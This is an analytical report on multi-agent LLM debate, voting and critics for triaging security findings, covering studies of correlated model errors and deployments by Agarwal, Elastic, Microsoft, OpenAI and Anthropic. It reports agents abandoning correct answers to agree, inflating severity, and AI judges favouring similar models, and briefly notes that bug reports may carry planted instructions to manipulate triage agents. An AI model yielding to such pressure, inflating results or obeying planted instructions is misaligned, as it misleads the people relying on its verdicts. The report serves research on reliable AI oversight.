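Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. The agents still gave up right answers about as often, and in many cases more often. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so this doesn't show what training with a real reward would do. The models they tested are also weak by current standards, although Claude Sonnet 4 fell into similar agreement traps in experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

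### When a second review finds mostly noise

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested a task closer to a security scan. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In one version, the reviewer stopped after a single pass. In another, it asked questions of the author, which was another session of the same model, and a new session then read the answers and reviewed the work again.

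| Method | Real errors found, of 5 | False findings | F1 | F1 on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 | 0.354 |
| Second review after questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 | 0.284 |
| Second review from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 | 0.255 |

After questions and answers, the second review added about nine false findings for every new real one. Song attributes this to pressure on reviewers to report something new after they have found the easy errors. Some reviewers also began criticizing the author's answers instead of the work. In pilot tests, telling reviewers not to do this reduced false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5 per item.

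A vote did better. When Song ran three separate reviews and kept only findings that at least two of them reported, F1 was 0.393. The vote took three model calls per item, while the version with questions and answers took four. The gain over a single review was small, and Song gives no significance test for it.

These results apply more to finding vulnerabilities than to checking them. The totals for two rounds combine the findings from both reviews, so the second review could add false findings but not withdraw earlier ones. In triage, another round examines an existing finding and may remove a false positive. The study also used only one model, and a program matched its findings to planted errors.

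### Studies in which more rounds helped

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model judge answers, discuss their verdicts for up to ten rounds and then vote. Across six benchmarks and several models, discussion beat an immediate vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six benchmarks, including from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks.

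The researchers also prove that discussion beats voting, but under different assumptions from those of Choi and colleagues. At least one agent must start with reasoning that fits the correct interpretation of the task better than any other. Agents then treat each response as separate evidence about which interpretation is correct. But by the second round, the agents have read one another's answers, so their responses may no longer be separate.

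Their stopping rule ends the discussion when the distribution of correct verdicts changes little for two rounds in a row. This usually happened after four to seven rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one point compared with running all ten. A security team couldn't use the rule directly, because nobody knows which verdicts are correct in a new queue. It could track how many agents call each finding real, but that count may be stable only because the agents agree on a wrong verdict. In the experiments, the seven agents tended to end up either all correct or all incorrect.

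The extra accuracy also required more model calls. Seven agents need seven calls to vote, but 42 if they then discuss for five rounds. Hu and colleagues didn't compare discussion with a vote among 42 agents, which would use the same number of calls.

Results on software tasks are mixed. Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) the Silver Bullet?*, used three debaters and an arbiter to translate programs into another language and to summarise code. Only 45% of the translated programs passed their tests, compared with 67% for an existing method using the same model. An arbiter that could reject every answer, explain why and restart the debate raised the pass rate to 67%. Stopping as soon as the arbiter accepted an answer lowered it to 11%. The summaries produced by debate matched the code much better on one measure, but scored worse on several comparisons with summaries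 written by people.

In 62% of the translation debates where the arbiter found no acceptable answer, the agents had started out disagreeing and ended up agreeing.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, make a stronger case for discussion. They asked pairs of different models to detect mistakes in AI-written answers. When the agents argued for opposing sides, the result was often far worse than the better agent alone, and when they sought agreement, it was close to the two agents' average. In a third version, the agents were told to add missing evidence, admit valid points and check quotations. Only this version beat the better agent on average, and Chen and colleagues report that it also beat voting with the same number of tokens. Their main measure, F2, gives extra weight to recall. Flagging every answer in a balanced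 set would score 83%, so a triage team would also need to see the precision.

### The cost of checking one finding

Suppose the code and the finding take up 4,000 tokens and each agent's statement takes up 500. In the debate below, each side makes one statement per round, and every agent reads the earlier statements.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, then an arbiter | 2 | 8,500 |
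| Three independent reviews and a vote | 3 | 12,000 |
| Three-round debate, then an arbiter | 7 | 38,500 |

A team could run seven independent reviews on the same budget as the debate, or nine if it counts tokens read. Agents that search a repository make many more calls than this, but the comparison still applies if every method gets the same total budget.

A critic can point to something the arbiter overlooked, but if it misses `make_thumbnail`, the arbiter has to find that route itself.

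Voting corrects occasional mistakes well. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of seven is right 97% of the time. Shared mistakes reduce this gain. Voting works badly when the decisive fact is hard to find. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of spotting `make_thumbnail` and otherwise calls the finding false. A majority spots it 35% of the time with three reviewers and only 29% with seven.

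But with three reviewers, at least one finds the route 78% of the time, and with seven, at least one finds it 97% of the time. Pooling the reviewers' evidence may therefore work better than pooling their verdicts. Three reviewers could each list the routes they found, and an arbiter could then open the cited files, which would take four calls in total. The reviewers would also produce more false claims, so this works only if the arbiter checks the claims. No agent did that in MultiVer.

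A longer debate can correct an error that remains after the first exchange, as in the image-parser example, but only if one side notices it. Each round also gives the arbiter another chance to accept a false argument. When the agents had nothing new to look up, rebuttals did not improve accuracy in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, and an extra round helped only the weaker arbiter in the debate training by Kenton and colleagues.

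A team could therefore start with one critic and run another round only when an agent names a file or route that nobody has examined. It could test whether the extra rounds are worth running by comparing the debate with a seven-way vote on the same labelled findings.

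## Errors that the agents share

A debate can correct a mistake only if one of the agents notices it. Sometimes a finding includes a false premise that neither agent questions. The agents argue about other points, and the arbiter weighs only those. Giving the agents opposing instructions doesn't prevent this, because the instructions change what they argue for but not what they know.

The finding in the image-parser example depends on the premise that a comment's length can be anything up to 65,535, because the file stores it in two bytes. Suppose the program keeps only the lower byte when it reads that number. Then `size` never exceeds 255, and the 256-byte buffer can't overflow. The pessimistic agent still points to `make_thumbnail`, the optimistic agent still replies that thumbnails run with few privileges, and the arbiter calls the finding valid and of medium severity. None of them has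 opened the function that reads the length. The optimistic agent could have won by attacking the premise, but that incentive doesn't work on an agent that believes the premise.

Agents can share a false premise because they learned the same wrong association in training or because they all read the same misleading claim.

### A padding oracle that did not exist

The best-documented case comes from the bug-hunting campaign that Agarwal described in April 2026. It concerns how OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, handles CMS, a format for encrypted messages. The sender encrypts the message with a new key, adds padding (filler bytes in a fixed pattern) to that key, and encrypts the result with the recipient's public key.

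In a Bleichenbacher attack, an attacker who has intercepted the encrypted key sends the recipient's software many altered versions of it and watches the responses. If the responses reveal which versions had valid padding, the attacker can gradually work out the original key. Cryptographers call such a leak a padding oracle.

An agent reported a padding oracle in OpenSSL. Ten agents reviewed the finding, including an arbiter from a more capable model tier, and unanimously confirmed it with a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. All of them assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real message key. On that assumption, decryption would succeed when the padding was valid and fail when it was not, and an attacker could tell the two apart.

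But the assumption holds only for the original encrypted key. An altered version that happens to have valid padding produces a wrong key, and the message then fails its integrity check, so the attacker sees the same failure as with invalid padding. Another agent, with a fresh context, compiled OpenSSL and tested three cases. The two with a wrong key returned identical values, so the oracle did not exist.

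Agarwal reports in the detailed account that ten agents wrongly endorsed the finding, but elsewhere in the paper gives the number as more than 80, including some instructed to attack the finding. The whole campaign used more than 80 agents, so ten is probably the number that reviewed this finding.

Agarwal blames assumptions the agents shared from training. That is plausible, because padding oracles are a famous kind of flaw. But the agents were also given the same claim, and the case can't show whether they would have made the assumption without it. Agarwal also mentions a habit carried over from reviewing the C++ standard, where agents could only reason about the text. With OpenSSL they could have run the code, but at first they didn't. The campaign predates the final version of Agarwal's pipeline, so the failure doesn't test that version.

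### Other unanimous mistakes

Three agents made a similar error with wolfSSL, another encryption library. They were checking whether it properly erased private keys for ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme. All three used the same specification and misread the byte order in the same way. A more capable agent that had not seen their reasoning caught the error. It could have succeeded because it was more capable or because it started fresh.

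Agents can also all be wrong to dismiss a finding. They rejected an integer overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they believed an attack would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack work, tried other values for the dimensions used in the overflowing calculation and triggered the flaw with 4.8 kilobytes. The finding became a published vulnerability. An agent on the pessimistic side did correct a shared mistake in this case, but only after it had a specific search to carry out.

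Agarwal concludes that unanimity should not by itself raise confidence in a finding. The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, because a few striking failures show only that agents can agree on a wrong verdict. The paper doesn't report how often unanimous verdicts were right, so readers can't estimate how much confidence unanimity should add.

### The same problem in programs written by people

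Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program and the computer uses the output that most versions produce. If the versions fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran all of them on a million random test cases.

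Every program was right on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests, an estimate calculated from the published test statistic. One program failed on 97 tests, and a program from the other university also failed on 94 of them.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that the angle between three points on a straight line could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The specification had already been used in an earlier experiment and revised, and Knight and Leveson don't think it caused these faults. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others,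 so different people make mistakes in the same places. They tested only one small application, and they caution that their result doesn't mean N-version programming never works.

Language models produce shared faults that are harder to recognise. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a problem on which 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the failures happened because the programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Two security agents could likewise disagree about the details of a finding while making the same mistake.

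### How often models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models picked the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
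| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. In the researchers' statistical model for Helm, two models from different companies with average accuracy would agree about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two points. On HuggingFace, a shared company added about seven points, and the same increase in accuracy added about five.

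These percentages don't apply directly to triage. A finding is either real or false, so two agents that are both wrong about it always agree. A security team needs to know how often both are wrong about the same finding, which depends on both their error rates and how similar the agents are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, even if their errors are independent. For questions with two possible answers, their measure of similarity comes down to:

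similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues also found, using the full version of this measure, that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies tested models that are now old, so the results can't show how similar current models' errors are.

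The arbiter can share the agents' errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Kim and colleagues, who used one model's answers to grade another's, explain how this can happen. If both models give the same wrong answer, the grader counts it as right.

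Neither study tested debates, but their results suggest two risks. If all three roles run on one model, neither side gains an advantage from resembling the arbiter, but an error they all share can go unnoticed. If only one side shares the arbiter's model, the arbiter may favour that side.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose each of three reviewers endorses a false finding 30% of the time and a real one 90% of the time. If their judgements are independent, all three endorse a false finding 2.7% of the time (0.3³) and a real one 72.9% of the time (0.9³). Unanimous endorsement is therefore 27 times as likely for a real finding as for a false one.

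Now suppose that 60% of the time all the reviewers copy one shared judgement, which has the same error rates, and otherwise judge independently. The probabilities of unanimous endorsement become:

false finding: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3³ = 0.191

real finding: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.832

The ratio falls to about 4.4 to 1. The 60% here is an assumption for this example and is unrelated to the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured on Helm.

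More reviewers don't solve the problem:

| Reviewers | Ratio if independent | All endorse a false finding, with copying | All endorse a real finding, with copying | Ratio with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 30.0% | 90.0% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 19.1% | 83.2% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 18.0% | 67.9% | 3.8 to 1 |

The chance that all the reviewers endorse a false finding can't fall below 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, however many reviewers the team adds. Unanimity among ten reviewers is slightly weaker evidence than unanimity among three, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who rejects a real finding. Ten endorsements, as in the OpenSSL case, may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

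In a queue of 1,000 findings with 50 real ones, three independent reviewers would unanimously accept about 36 real findings and 26 false ones, for a precision of 59%. With the shared judgement, they would accept about 42 real findings and 181 false ones, for a precision of 19%.

When no agent in a debate contests a point, the effect is similar to a vote for it. The arbiter may conclude from the optimistic agent's silence that the point survived an attack, when that agent never doubted it.

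Researchers who study panels of AI judges use a formula that converts a number of votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. ρ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one.

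*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check labels for online shopping and estimated that the judges' votes were worth 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, three judges from one family are worth about 1.5 votes and three from different families about 1.8.

In the example with three reviewers, the share of copied judgements equals the correlation between any two of them. With the two correlations from the shopping labels, unanimity would favour "real" by about 4.8 to 1 for reviewers from one family and 6.6 to 1 for reviewers from different families, both far below the 27 to 1 for independent reviewers. Correlations for security findings may be higher or lower than for shopping labels.

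### Bringing in another model family

Agarwal's pipeline ends with a critic from a different model family, which receives only a summary of the finding and where in the code to start. On libfuse, a library for building file systems, this critic found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved. It also found three bugs that those reviewers had missed. With only 19 fixes, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 40%.

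Across all the campaigns, the critic rejected about five findings, which Agarwal puts at about 3% of all rejections. The share is small partly because the critic came last, after the other stages had removed most of the false findings. About 36 findings survived every stage, so the critic rejected roughly one in eight of those that reached it. Without the critic, the rejected findings would have moved towards disclosure.

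It isn't clear how much of this came from the change of family, because any additional reviewer may find something new. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison of two families on the same code, because the researchers hadn't measured how many new findings a second run of one family would produce. Agarwal reports that additional agents from the first family did not catch the libfuse errors, but gives no numbers for that comparison.

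Song (2026) ran a more controlled test in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material, and GPT-5.4 was the strongest outside reviewer. Two Claude reviews in separate fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%.

The apparent benefit of mixing may just mean that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the items where every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Outside reviewers from a cheaper model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. For code alone, a fresh Claude review had an F1 of 40.7% and the best outside reviewer had 37.2%, though Song didn't test whether that difference was significant.

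Even models from different developers missed many of the same errors. In the mixed pair, the Claude review missed 94 errors and the GPT-5.4 review missed 86. If the misses had been independent, the two reviews would have shared about 54 of them, but they shared 65. Some errors may have been harder to find, the explanation Knight and Leveson considered for their programmers.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by looking for Korean keywords, but most of the Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found.

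Another model family can also add its own mistakes. In a keyword search, Song found that at least 136 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false findings claimed that a feature or tool in the material did not exist. The reviewers may not have learned about those features and tools. A security agent that doesn't know about a recent function could likewise dismiss a real finding about it.

The best result for mixing model families comes from *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI checked a public test case with planted defects. Each model missed different defects, and together the three found them all. This was one small test, but it shows that models from different families don't always make the same errors.

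### Starting with a fresh context

A reviewer in a new session doesn't see the reasoning that led to a finding, so it has less reason to defend that reasoning. Agarwal cites Song's *Cross-Context Review* as evidence that fresh reviews are better, with a p-value of 0.008. But in the revised version, Song (2026) explains that this p-value came from the first of three runs and that the advantage did not hold up across all three.

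| Review by the same model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, seeing only the work | 28.6% |
| One review in the session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| Second review in that session | 21.7% |

The 1.5-point difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, but it would have been if Song had not excluded one run of same-session reviews whose records looked unreliable. The fresh review's lead over a second review in the same session is significant with or without that run. A team that wants a second opinion therefore has good reason to start a new session, but weaker reason to expect a fresh review to beat a single review in the original session.

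A fresh session also leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. In the later study, two fresh Claude reviews shared 52% of their detected errors. A fresh review and one from the original session shared 60%, so changing the session didn't seem to change which errors Claude found. A fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%.

Fresh context should help most when the shared error comes from the material the agents were given, but only if the new agent doesn't receive the same error. The first attackers in Agarwal's pipeline see only the claim, but would still read any false premise in it. A team could give one agent only the code and a neutral question, such as what OpenSSL returns when someone alters the encrypted key. That agent would have to work out the answer before learning what the others believed.

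### When one good model beats a mixture

Adding a different model can make the group worse if the new model is weak. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method in which one model combines answers from several others. It compared a mixture of six models with Self-MoA, which combines six answers from the best one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, Self-MoA scored 65.7% and the mixture 59.1%.

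The mixture lost mainly because its members were uneven in quality. The best model scored 53.1% alone and the weakest 25.4%. When the researchers varied quality and diversity on three other benchmarks, increasing either one improved the results, but quality had the larger effect on all three.

Diversity sometimes helped when the models were similarly good. When 30 answers from one model had already been combined, adding a second model of about equal ability raised accuracy by about two points, whereas adding one that was five points worse lowered it by more than 1.5 points. In another test with two models of nearly equal accuracy, however, six answers from one model scored 71.3% and an even mixture of the two scored 70.7%.

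These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and measured the quality of a combined answer, but a critic can be useful by finding one false premise even if it is worse at everything else. Repeated sampling is also unlikely to remove a mistake that the model makes every time. The results are a reason to test a second model before adding it, especially if it could reject findings.

### Different evidence and a test for overlap

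Agents that look at different evidence may avoid some mistakes that different models would share if they all read the same evidence. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which several models voted on risky proposals. When all the models read the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of the proposals. A version with independent sources approved 22.9%. For a security finding, one agent could read the code, another the project's documentation and a third the results of running the program.

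The arbiter can also list the assumptions that both sides share and check each one. The list would have included that valid padding yields the real key in the OpenSSL case, and the two-byte length in the variant of the image parser. This takes little work, but none of these studies tested it, and an arbiter that makes the same error as the debaters might approve the false assumption without checking it.

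A team can measure how much two agents' errors overlap by using findings whose status it already knows. Suppose each agent accepts 30 of 100 false findings. If their errors were independent, they would both accept about nine of the same ones. If they both accept 22, the correlation is:

ρ = (0.22 − 0.3²) / (0.3 − 0.3²) = 0.62

Suppose two agents check 100 false findings and both accept 22 of them. Replacing one agent with an equally accurate model from another family reduces this overlap to 15. A weaker model that accepted 50 of the false findings would also reduce the overlap to 15 if its errors were completely independent of the remaining agent's. The correlation alone would make the weaker model look better, but both replacements let the same number of false findings past the pair. The team should therefore count the false findings that both agents accept and the real findings that both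 dismiss.

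## Use on real software and tests that settle a finding

Benchmark findings are already labelled as real or false, but new findings in real software are not, so a team has to judge its system by whether a maintainer accepts the report, an engineer reaches the same verdict, or a test makes the program fail. Published accounts rely on different checks, so their figures don't all measure the same thing.

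### Refute-or-Promote stage by stage

Agarwal describes in unusual detail how opposing agents were used on real software. The Refute-or-Promote campaign had seven targets, including encryption libraries, major compilers and the C++ standard.

Before any debate, agents take the latest stable release of the program, because maintainers routinely reject findings about unreleased code. They collect past vulnerabilities from the project and similar ones, and list the parts of the code that developers changed most in the past year. At least three "hunter" agents then search different parts of the program. Each has to explain why its own candidate might not be exploitable before reporting it. The candidates then go through four stages:

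| Stage | Who takes part | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent for the finding, two against | The two opponents see only the bare claim |
| B | Two agents for, three against | Some see a full summary, some only the claim, and one opponent from a stronger model sees selected parts |
| C | Agents that run a test, then agents that challenge the severity | The running program |
| D | A critic from another model family | A short summary and where in the code to start |

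A candidate survives stage A only if its advocate describes a plausible attack and neither opponent refutes it from the code. This rule favours rejection. If each opponent wrongly refuted 10% of real findings, independently of the others, the two opponents would together remove 19% of them. If each of the three opponents in stage B could also reject a finding alone, the total loss would be 41%. Agarwal doesn't give a fixed rule for stage B, so the second figure only illustrates how losses could add up.

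Agarwal added the running test after ten reviewers endorsed the OpenSSL padding oracle that didn't exist. If a test needs a different platform or more computing power, agents set up a cloud machine for it. A candidate with a strong argument but no successful test can go on to stage D with a warning attached, but Agarwal won't disclose it until a test confirms it.

The agents that challenged severity lowered the score in eight of nine measured cases. Baxevanis also finds that agents inflate severity to match how dramatic their write-ups sound. But a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, and Agarwal doesn't say how the nine revised scores compared with independent ratings.

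If the critic in stage D refutes only part of a finding, the finding goes back to an earlier stage for correction.

### From 171 candidates to 36

The pipeline rejected about 135 of about 171 security candidates, or 79%, and left about 36. The percentages for the separate stages are less reliable. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates and stage B about 42% of the rest, which leaves about 37. By those figures, stages C and D together would have rejected only one candidate, yet the critic in stage D alone rejected about five. Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, no second person checked the assignments, and some campaigns added new candidates partway through.

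Agarwal used the settled version of the pipeline in the two later campaigns, on lcms2 and wolfSSL, and rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%). With so few candidates, the underlying rate could be from about 66% to 93%. Neither rate shows that the rejections were right, because a program that discarded four in five findings at random would have a similar rate.

Outside acceptance is better evidence. Four findings received CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue: two in libfuse, one in lcms2 and one in OpenSSL. Developers also merged eight security fixes that have no CVE number, though the status of two of them is disputed. Outsiders had therefore accepted about 12 of the 36 or so survivors. Others may be real and still awaiting review, so the precision of the final set could be far above a third, but nobody can calculate it yet. (Agarwal also reports "36+ outcomes", but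 that is a separate count that includes more than 20 defects in technical specifications.)

The campaign cost about $250 in subscription fees, or about $62 per CVE number, not counting Agarwal's time. People still chose the targets, overrode some verdicts and negotiated severity. One experienced operator ran the whole campaign, and no one else has repeated it.

Agarwal didn't remove the stages one at a time to see what each contributed. The choice of software affected the results. About 15 agents produced two CVE numbers on libfuse, while more than 80 produced none on Chrome. The method also kept changing, with 56 rules written in response to mistakes on OpenSSL, so the early successes don't show what the final version can do.

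### A real vulnerability that every agent rejected

Agarwal didn't measure recall, but the lcms2 finding proves that the pipeline could reject a real vulnerability.

lcms2 translates colours between devices such as screens and printers, and many programs that display PDFs rely on it. A colour profile can contain a table with several dimensions. The library multiplies their sizes to decide how much memory to reserve, and stores the result in a 32-bit number, which can't exceed about 4.29 billion. A larger product wraps around and starts again from zero. lcms2 checked for this only after multiplying. In one example from Agarwal (2026), in *lcms2 <= 2.18 CubeSize() integer overflow*, a product of about 4.3 billion becomes 1,529. The library then reserves about nine kilobytes and later reads far outside them.

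The agents had unanimously rejected the flaw because they thought an attack needed a huge file. Agarwal overrode them and ordered the search that found a much smaller trigger. Agarwal later built a 992-byte PDF that crashed several document programs and a file-preview service on a standard installation of Ubuntu 24.04. Because of the preview service, a user could set off the crash just by opening the folder that contained the PDF.

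The developers had already corrected the calculation in their development code in February and March 2026, and released version 2.19 with the fix on April 24. The flaw would probably have disappeared from later releases even if Agarwal had accepted the agents' verdict. But without a public report, companies that ship older versions would have had less reason to apply the fix. The US National Vulnerability Database raised the flaw's severity score from 4.0 to 7.5 out of 10, while Red Hat's *Bug 2459420 (CVE-2026-41254)* (2026) rates it medium.

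The case also shows how other people's false positives can keep a maintainer from reading a real report. The maintainer closed Agarwal's private report without replying. On the same security mailing list, sam pointed to a new notice that the project now deletes security advisories without checking them because it receives so much spam.

Nobody knows how many of the other rejected candidates were real. Agarwal proposes sending every unanimous rejection to a new agent that sees only the claim and must try to confirm it, but hasn't tested this. A team could also re-examine a random sample of its rejections, though even a fairly large sample could miss every real finding. If ten of 135 rejected findings were real, a sample of 30 would miss all ten about 7% of the time.

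### Elastic compares its system with its engineers

Elastic measured how often its triage system agrees with the company's engineers. One agent analyses a bug bounty report in eight steps. A second agent, a critic with no assigned side, reads the same report and forms its own view before seeing the analysis, which it can then accept, adjust or reject.

On 764 old reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with the engineers 85% of the time. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, so if an engineer dismissed a real vulnerability and the system dismisses it too, Elastic counts a success. Such shared mistakes are likely, because Elastic developed the system's rules by comparing its verdicts with the engineers' decisions on more than 3,300 reports. Elastic doesn't say whether those reports included the 764 used in the test.

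The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the reports the engineers accepted. If they had accepted 15%, a system that rejected everything would also have agreed with them 85% of the time. Elastic doesn't give the acceptance rate for the 764, but it reports precision for a sample of 300 used while writing the rules. Over five rounds of changes, precision rose from 52% to 68% and agreement from 75% to 84%. Even after the last round, about a third of the reports the system would have accepted were ones that engineers had rejected.

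Elastic found that the reviewer caught errors in roughly 15% of cases, typically an inflated severity score or a failure to recognise an intended feature. Elastic doesn't report how often the reviewer's objections were wrong, or how well the first agent did without a reviewer. The reviewer also checks whether the analysis has simply adopted the reporter's description, a mistake that early versions made in more than 30% of cases. Submitted reports are untrusted text, and some may contain instructions meant to manipulate the agents.

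A typical report costs about $2 to process. The analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15, and a test of the reported attack, which Elastic runs for about 30% of reports, adds $0.80 to $4.90. The $2 doesn't include the time of the engineer who makes every final decision. Elastic expects each decision to take minutes instead of the usual half-hour or more, but hasn't published measurements.

The system had been in use for several weeks when Elastic described it. It receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has passed on for validation. These may be harder to judge than the historical reports, so agreement could be lower in practice.

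### Debate as one step in a larger scan

*TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses VulTrial's mock court on open-source software. A university team and Singapore's government technology agency built the system. By March 2026, it had analysed code from more than 127,000 repositories and found 203 vulnerabilities that developers confirmed and fixed, 118 of which had CVE numbers.

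These are much stronger outcomes than a benchmark score, but they don't show how much the debate contributed. TitanCA first compares each function with a database of known vulnerable code. If a language model confirms a match, the system flags the function and skips the remaining steps, so some of the 203 vulnerabilities may never have been debated. Other functions go to a trained filter, and only those it classifies as vulnerable reach the debate. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the 203 were found by each route, or how many findings developers rejected.

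The debate originally ran in parallel with the filter, but it now runs last because it needs several model calls for each function. This saves money but lowers recall, because the debate can't recover vulnerable functions that the filter has dismissed. In tests, the filter kept just over 77% of vulnerable functions.

Zhang and colleagues consider false positives more damaging than false negatives, because developers who receive too many warnings stop reading them. They therefore prefer a score called F0.3 to the usual F1:

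F0.3 = 1.09 × precision × recall / (0.09 × precision + recall)

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 40% | 53% | 74% |
| Thorough | 50% | 90% | 64% | 52% |

The thorough checker scores higher on F1 and the cautious one scores higher on F0.3, so a team should decide which mistakes matter more before using either score to choose a system.

Microsoft's scanning system, codenamed MDASH, also includes a debate. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), some agents look for flaws and others argue for and against each finding, focusing on whether an attacker can reach and exploit it. The system then merges duplicates and, where the type of flaw allows, builds an input to trigger the flaw. It gives more weight to findings that the debating agents can't refute. Microsoft doesn't publish how often the agents refute real flaws and how often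 they refute false ones, which would show how much weight this deserves.

MDASH found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a private test driver and reported no false ones. On old versions of two Windows components, it found 96% of 28 known vulnerabilities in one and all seven in the other. Seven is a small sample, and a system with a true recall of 65% would find all seven about one time in 20. Microsoft doesn't give the number of false positives or the precision for those two components, and it doesn't provide a comparison with the debate switched off. MDASH also helped Microsoft's engineers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, which shows that the system as a whole is useful.

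### How OpenAI and Anthropic check findings

OpenAI's Codex Security relies mainly on tests. It tries to reproduce likely vulnerabilities in an isolated copy of the software and keeps the commands, outputs and results for a person to inspect. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, a finding is labeled "validated" after a successful test. If the test fails, the finding stays "unvalidated", and engineers can adjust the test and try again.

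When OpenAI launched the tool as a research preview, it reported that false-positive rates had fallen by more than 50% during the trial period, and findings with overstated severity by more than 90%. It gave no starting rates, so it is unclear how much work false positives still created for developers. A rate that halved could have fallen from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%.

Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a tool with several stages of verification, in which Claude re-examines each result to prove or disprove it, then rates the result's severity and its own confidence. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* calls this a separate triage pass. Neither page mentions agents arguing opposing sides or gives an error rate for the check.

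Anthropic also uses outside security firms to check findings from its own searches of open-source code. Its update on Project Glasswing, which uses the model Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities, gives results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Six firms assessed nearly all of them. They found 90.6% valid but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%, so about 31% of the valid findings were rated too high. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details behind its figures and that developers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities.

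By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). An unpatched finding may still be real, since many maintainers have more reports than they can handle. Maintainers can also disagree with outside firms about what counts as a vulnerability, as the curl team did when it accepted only five of 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner as security problems.

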